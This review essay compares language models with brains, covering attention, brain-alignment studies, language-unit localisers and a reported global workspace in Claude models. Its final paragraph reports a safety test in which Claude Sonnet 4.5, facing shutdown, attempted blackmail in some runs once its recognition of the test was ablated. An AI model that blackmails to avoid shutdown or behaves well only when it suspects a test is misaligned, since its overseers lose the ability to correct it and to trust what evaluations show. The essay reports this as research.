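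Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies stop after finding a component that affects a behaviour and call it a mechanism, without specifying what it does. They cite research on how a language model recalls facts. Researchers had located factual information in certain middle layers, but changing those layers did not edit the facts as expected. Similarly, neuroscientists long knew which brain circuits were involved in understanding speech, but they understood each circuit's function better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires.

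We can also know that a part matters without knowing what it does. In an example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption seems to come from suddenly disturbing other circuits that receive signals from the region, so it is a poor guide to what the region itself does.

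Ablating part of a network can cause a related problem, even though the network's weights don't change afterwards. When researchers switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between words in a language model, later components can partly compensate within the same calculation, by an amount that varies with the input. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own role with the response of the rest of the network.

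Hu and colleagues organise such lessons as questions that a researcher should answer before claiming to have found a mechanism:

- Is this the right kind of part to study, or would a group of units or a pattern over time explain more?
- Does the network use the information that a probe can read?
- What operation does the part perform?
- How do the parts depend on each other?
- What stays the same in other conditions, or in another network trained on the same task?

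The researcher also has to ask how much each answer depends on the measurement method. A study does not have to cover the whole list, and a later answer may lead the researcher to reconsider which part to study.

An experiment on mice shows how to answer the question about dependence. While a mouse waits to make a movement, cells on both sides of a frontal area carry activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity there was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they could have concluded that the side they silenced didn't matter.

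Vilas and colleagues also warn against trying to avoid assumptions by starting from the smallest parts and working upwards. Projects to map all the brain's connections were supposed to use that detail to explain thought, but critics say they "overpromised and underdelivered". Researchers still had to decide which parts to record, which conditions to test and what counted as a response. Interpretability researchers make the same choices when they study individual units without asking whether units are the right parts to study.

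They also usually begin with small models and simple behaviours, because their tools work on these. Vilas and colleagues point out that in most of this research, people assume, without any guarantee, that the approach will extend to the large systems they want to understand.

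## Whether the argument extends to language models

Most of the large systems that people now want to understand are language models, but the evidence for premise 2 comes mainly from networks that label photographs. A language model receives text and predicts what comes next. Schyns, Snoek and Daube had a different task in mind, though one could call this categorisation because the model chooses one token (a word or a piece of a word) out of tens of thousands. Many leading models also accept images, so the image results are still somewhat relevant. Premise 3 concerns the record of neuroscience and doesn't depend on the kind of network, but premises 1 and 2 need new support for language models.

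### What attention computes

Nearly all language models are transformers. As Keller and Eisenmann explain, a transformer first gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its possible meanings. The vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. Attention then passes information between tokens:

1. From each token's vector, the network calculates three new ones, known as a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v). The weights for these calculations come from training.
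2. The network multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token it can use. In a model that writes text, these are the current token and all earlier ones.
3. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and adds the total to the current token's vector.

The weight that token i gives to token j is

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

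where d is the length of the query and key vectors.

Suppose the network is processing "bat" and can use "baseball", "the" and "bat" itself. If q·k/√d is 2 for "baseball" and 0 for the other two words, "baseball" gets a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. Let the first number in each vector stand for sport and the second for animals. If the value vector is (1, −1) for "baseball" and (0, 0) for the others, the weighted total is (0.79, −0.79). Adding this to a starting vector of (1, 1) for "bat" gives (1.79, 0.21), which leaves little of the animal meaning.

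After training, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image. In a transformer, attention makes the influence of one token on another depend on the text. Many attention heads do this calculation in parallel, and then a feed-forward layer of ordinary units processes each token separately. The transformer repeats these two steps over many layers.

### Where transformers came from

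Attention began as an improvement to machine translation. The translation networks of the mid-2010s were recurrent, so they processed a sentence one word at a time, and they compressed it into a fixed-size vector. In 2014, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio let such a network use the original words while it produced the translation. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*.

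Keller and Eisenmann give two reasons why this worked better. A recurrent network that reads a novel has to overwrite details from the early chapters to make room for later ones. It also has to read in order, so engineers cannot process all the words of a document in parallel during training.

Neither reason has anything to do with the brain. Attention calculates a weighted average, although its name recalls psychology. The designers also removed recurrence, which brains have. The transformer kept the unit in its feed-forward layers, but not the local detectors and pooling of convolutional networks. Premise 1 is therefore true of transformers only in a weak sense.

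Researchers have since found parallels between attention and biology. In 2020, Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention performs the same calculation as one step of a modern Hopfield network, a descendant of a 1982 model of associative memory. The network stores patterns x₁, x₂ and so on, and updates an incomplete pattern ξ to

ξ′ = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·ξ) / Σₘ exp(β xₘ·ξ)

This is the attention formula if ξ is the query, the stored patterns are both keys and values, and β is 1/√d. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2022) connected transformers with models of the hippocampus, which supports memory and navigation. When they changed how a transformer encodes position and trained it on spatial tasks, some of its units behaved like the cells that represent place and distance in the hippocampal system. Kozachkov and colleagues (2023) described how neurons and astrocytes, another type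 of brain cell, could carry out attention together.

These results weaken the objection that no brain could do what a transformer does. They don't show that the brain's language areas work this way, and they can't support premise 1, because the transformer's designers did not base it on these results. The hippocampal result has the closest link to real cells, but it concerns navigation and a modified transformer.

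Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, point out similarities between trained language models and the brain. One model had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, much as some cells in the human temporal lobe respond to the Sydney Opera House or to Jennifer Aniston. Language models also reuse small circuits, which recalls the theory that the cortex repeats a few simple motifs. Serre and Pavlick acknowledge that the models' circuits differ from biological ones.

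### Comparisons with the human language network

The human language network is a group of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words. To compare it with a language model, researchers record brain activity while people read or listen, give the model the same text, and usually calculate regression scores like those used for vision. Monkeys have no language, so researchers can't use recordings from them and depend on scanners and on electrodes that surgeons have implanted in patients for medical reasons.

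In an early study, Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with several sets of brain recordings, and the best transformers explained nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. Models that predicted the next word better usually matched the recordings more closely. Even untrained transformers did fairly well, which suggested that the architecture itself might be brain-like.

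Much of this now looks doubtful. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* examines many models and datasets, and identifies a particular problem with assigning sentences at random to the data for fitting and testing. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings from neighbouring moments resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If the first and third sentences of a passage are used for fitting and the second for testing, the regression can do well just by identifying the passage. Researchers can avoid this by keeping whole passages out of the fitting data.

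On the widely used datasets, two simple properties of the text, the rate at which words arrive and their position, predict brain activity about as well as trained models do. These properties fully account for untrained models' predictive success, which removes the main evidence that the architecture is brain-like. In one fMRI dataset of people reading short passages, most of a trained model's score comes from sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors, which represent "bat" the same way in every sentence. Information about context, which attention is designed to handle, adds only a little.

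### Jia's four tests

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, goes further and asks what a model would have to do besides predict brain activity. He reanalysed three main datasets of people listening to speech: Brain Treebank and Podcast ECoG, which use electrodes in or on the brain, and MEG-MASC, which uses magnetic recordings. There are four tests:

1. The model's activity must predict new recordings better than both a simple baseline and every control.
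2. The model must be related to the different recording sites in the same pattern as a real site is related to the others.
3. Removing one kind of information from the model's activity, such as how surprising each word is, must mainly harm predictions of the matching brain responses.
4. The result must come close enough to how reliably brain recordings predict one another.

The controls keep some properties of the model's activity and destroy others. One shifts the activity in time so that it no longer lines up with the words. Another substitutes random numbers that change equally smoothly over time. Others shuffle the order of the tokens or swap the labels of the layers. For the first test, the margin is

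margin = s(model) − max(s(baseline), s(control 1), …, s(control n))

where s is the prediction score. A model that scores 0.05 against a baseline of 0.03 looks successful, but it fails if any control scores 0.06.

| Test | Favourable results before the full controls | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 35 of 414 comparisons had a positive score; 196 beat the baseline | 0 |
| Pattern across sites | 1,224 of 2,304 were positive | 0 |
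| Removing information | 2,710 of 4,320 predictions got worse | 0 |
| Reliability | 809 reached at least a quarter of the ceiling | 0 |

Jia combined the evidence into 146 final decisions and judged in every one that the controls explained the apparent likeness. To check that a pass was possible, he inserted an artificial signal, which passed all four tests. He also ran the second test with brain recordings in place of the model. In Brain Treebank, patterns from one recording session matched those from another on all nine summary measures. But in Podcast ECoG, one person's brain failed to match another's on all nine. If a human brain can't pass with those recordings, a language model's failure there is very weak evidence against a likeness.

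The prediction results raise a bigger doubt, because in 379 of the 414 comparisons the model's score was not positive even before Jia applied any controls. There was hardly any apparent similarity for the controls to explain, so the analysis can't show that confounds produced the high scores other researchers found. His recordings or his way of processing them may have been too insensitive for these models.

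Requiring a model to beat every control is also harsh. If a model and eight controls were equally good, the model would come first by chance only one time in nine. Some controls also preserve real information about language. For example, swapping the layer labels replaces one layer's activity with another's from the same model, so a tie may show only that the choice of layer doesn't matter. Jia concedes that his controls can capture some genuine structure.

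The 4,320 failures on the third test aren't independent evidence either, because Jia failed them all on the grounds that nothing had passed the first. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the 146 final decisions, and the six models were tiny by current standards, with fewer than 2 billion parameters each. Jia concludes only that prediction scores aren't enough to establish alignment, and the study does not show that language models and brains have nothing in common.

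His second test follows work on vision. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that the pattern of similarity across visual areas is very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked image models often fail to reproduce it. Models with equivalent area-by-area scores can differ sharply on this test. Weak scoring methods are therefore a problem for both image and language models, and better language models alone won't solve it.

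### The case for the alignment results

Many studies of language models already use sound data splits and sensible baselines, and some of the similarity between these models and the brain survives further testing. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* finds that correlations with fMRI data remain after reducing the number of dimensions and when using new measures of similarity, and that they appear only for models trained on human language. The last result is hard to explain if any large set of numbers that tracks a word's position would produce the same correlations.

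The best evidence comes from predicting responses to new sentences and then testing the predictions. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 sentences and used activity from a GPT model to predict how strongly each sentence would activate the language network. They then searched for new sentences that should produce especially strong or weak responses, and the sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. A regression that had learned only to recognise passages could not have predicted responses to new sentences.

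But researchers can use a model to control a brain response even if the model doesn't share the steps that produce it, as with Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo's images for V4. Tuckute and colleagues found that the strength of the brain's response depended largely on how surprising and well formed a sentence was, so a very different system that tracked those two properties might have chosen similar sentences.

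Careful comparisons therefore support response equivalence to some extent, but Serre and Pavlick describe a case where the features behind the responses clearly differ. Centaur is a language model that researchers trained further to predict people's choices in hundreds of psychology experiments. This training also brought its internal activity closer to human fMRI. Yet in some experiments Centaur predicts choices accurately from regularities in the sequence of earlier choices, without any description of the task, whereas people have to know what the task is. It can therefore give the right answer for a reason no person would use, as did the network that recognised horses by a watermark.

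Researchers can also train a language model on brain recordings to make it more like a brain, a method that The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* calls brain-tuning. This could produce better models for neuroscience, but it wouldn't support premise 2 for ordinary language models, because researchers would have created the likeness on purpose.

### Localisers for language units

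Rabiza's examples of mechanistic research already include a language model that Anthropic decomposed with sparse autoencoders. Other researchers have taken whole experimental procedures from neuroscience.

The language network lies in a slightly different place in each person, so neuroscientists find it with a localiser. They scan someone who is reading sentences and lists of made-up words, and select the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the same with 18 language models in *The LLM Language Network*, selecting the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to made-up words. Ablating a small share of these units caused severe failures on language tests, whereas ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random ones did.

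This test is useful because it intervenes on the selected units. But random units are a fairly easy comparison, since many of them may have little effect on anything. A harder comparison would be equally active units that respond more strongly to something else. Specialisation is also harder to demonstrate in a language model than in a person. Some patients who have lost most of their language can still do arithmetic, but a language model receives an arithmetic problem as text, so damage to its language units could ruin its arithmetic as well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding in some models but not in others.

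### A workspace in a language model

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to those processes so that we can report it, reason with it and act on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts her posture without her noticing, but who can describe and change her plan to go shopping.

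Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with reportability and developed a tool, the Jacobian lens, to find patterns of activity that make a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂h(final layer, now or later) / ∂h(this layer, now)

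where h is the vector for a token. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts, so it reflects a general tendency to produce a word instead of its role in one sentence. Combining J with the model's output step gives one direction in the layer's activity for each token in the vocabulary. Activity that consists of a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, belongs to what they call the J-space.

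The J-space often contains words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in its J-space before it answers "8". When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to "6". Such swaps produced the expected answer on 70% of 50 similar questions.

Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language and a famous author who wrote in it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made it name French and Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected sentiment classification.

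Gurnee and colleagues also report three structural signs of a workspace:

- *Location.* The J-space has stable, abstract content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that it is mostly noise, and after that it mainly contains the next word.
- *Limited capacity.* It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. When the model reads a list of unrelated words, only about six of them are present at any one time.
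- *Broadcasting.* Feed-forward layers amplify its directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and certain attention heads pass its contents from token to token. When the researchers inserted a concept into the J-space, the model reported it 54% of the time. After they ablated the top 1% of those heads, it did so only 9% of the time, while ablating random heads caused no drop.

Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who had helped develop the theory. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) suggested further tests drawn from research on people, and Gurnee's team then ran one of them. The model reads a passage that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and has to name either the country the passage implies or a different one. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's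 ability to name the implied country, but when asked for a different one, it wrongly answered "France" about five times as often. Dehaene and Naccache compare this with the role of the prefrontal cortex in helping people and other primates suppress a habitual response.

### How far the likeness to a brain goes

Gurnee and colleagues selected the J-space for its effect on what the model writes, so its connection with verbal report partly follows from how they selected it. They also found that the J-space plays a role in silent reasoning and that many routine tasks do not depend on it, and the selection method did not guarantee either result. Training produced this organisation without anyone designing it, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and language models may have converged on a general solution for flexible thinking.

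That would be convergence in function. The experiments did not compare Claude with brain recordings, so they don't establish any of the three degrees of equivalence. The resemblance is to a theory of the brain, and that theory is disputed. In 2025, a large experiment by the Cogitate Consortium failed to find some of the brain activity the theory predicts.

The mechanism differs between the brain and Claude. According to the theory, loops between brain areas sustain the workspace, and special cells with long fibres connect it. In Claude, information passes through the layers once for each token, and the J-space uses the same units as everything else. Dehaene and Naccache reply that successive layers and the model's reading of its own output could each serve some of the functions of loops. Gurnee and colleagues add that they found no clearly separate modules like those that, in the theory,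 compete for the workspace.

Some of the similarity also comes from the transformer's design. Engineers gave each token a running vector that every layer can read and change, which works somewhat like a shared notice board. But the design doesn't explain why the model amplifies a small set of directions so much more than the rest, so the broadcasting result is the most interesting of the three structural signs.

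The evidence for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, is weaker. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two countries in different proportions. Activity in the early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about the start of the workspace it switched sharply to one country or the other. That fits the theory, but any system that must settle on one interpretation of an ambiguous word might do the same.

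Independent replication matters because Anthropic studied its own models, and the two commentators have a stake in the theory. Dehaene also acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft of the commentary. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

The finding helps explain the model's behaviour whether or not one accepts the comparison. In a safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Its J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and in 71% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When researchers ablated the directions for those words, it wrote this in only 3% of runs. It also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the ablation, so part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test.
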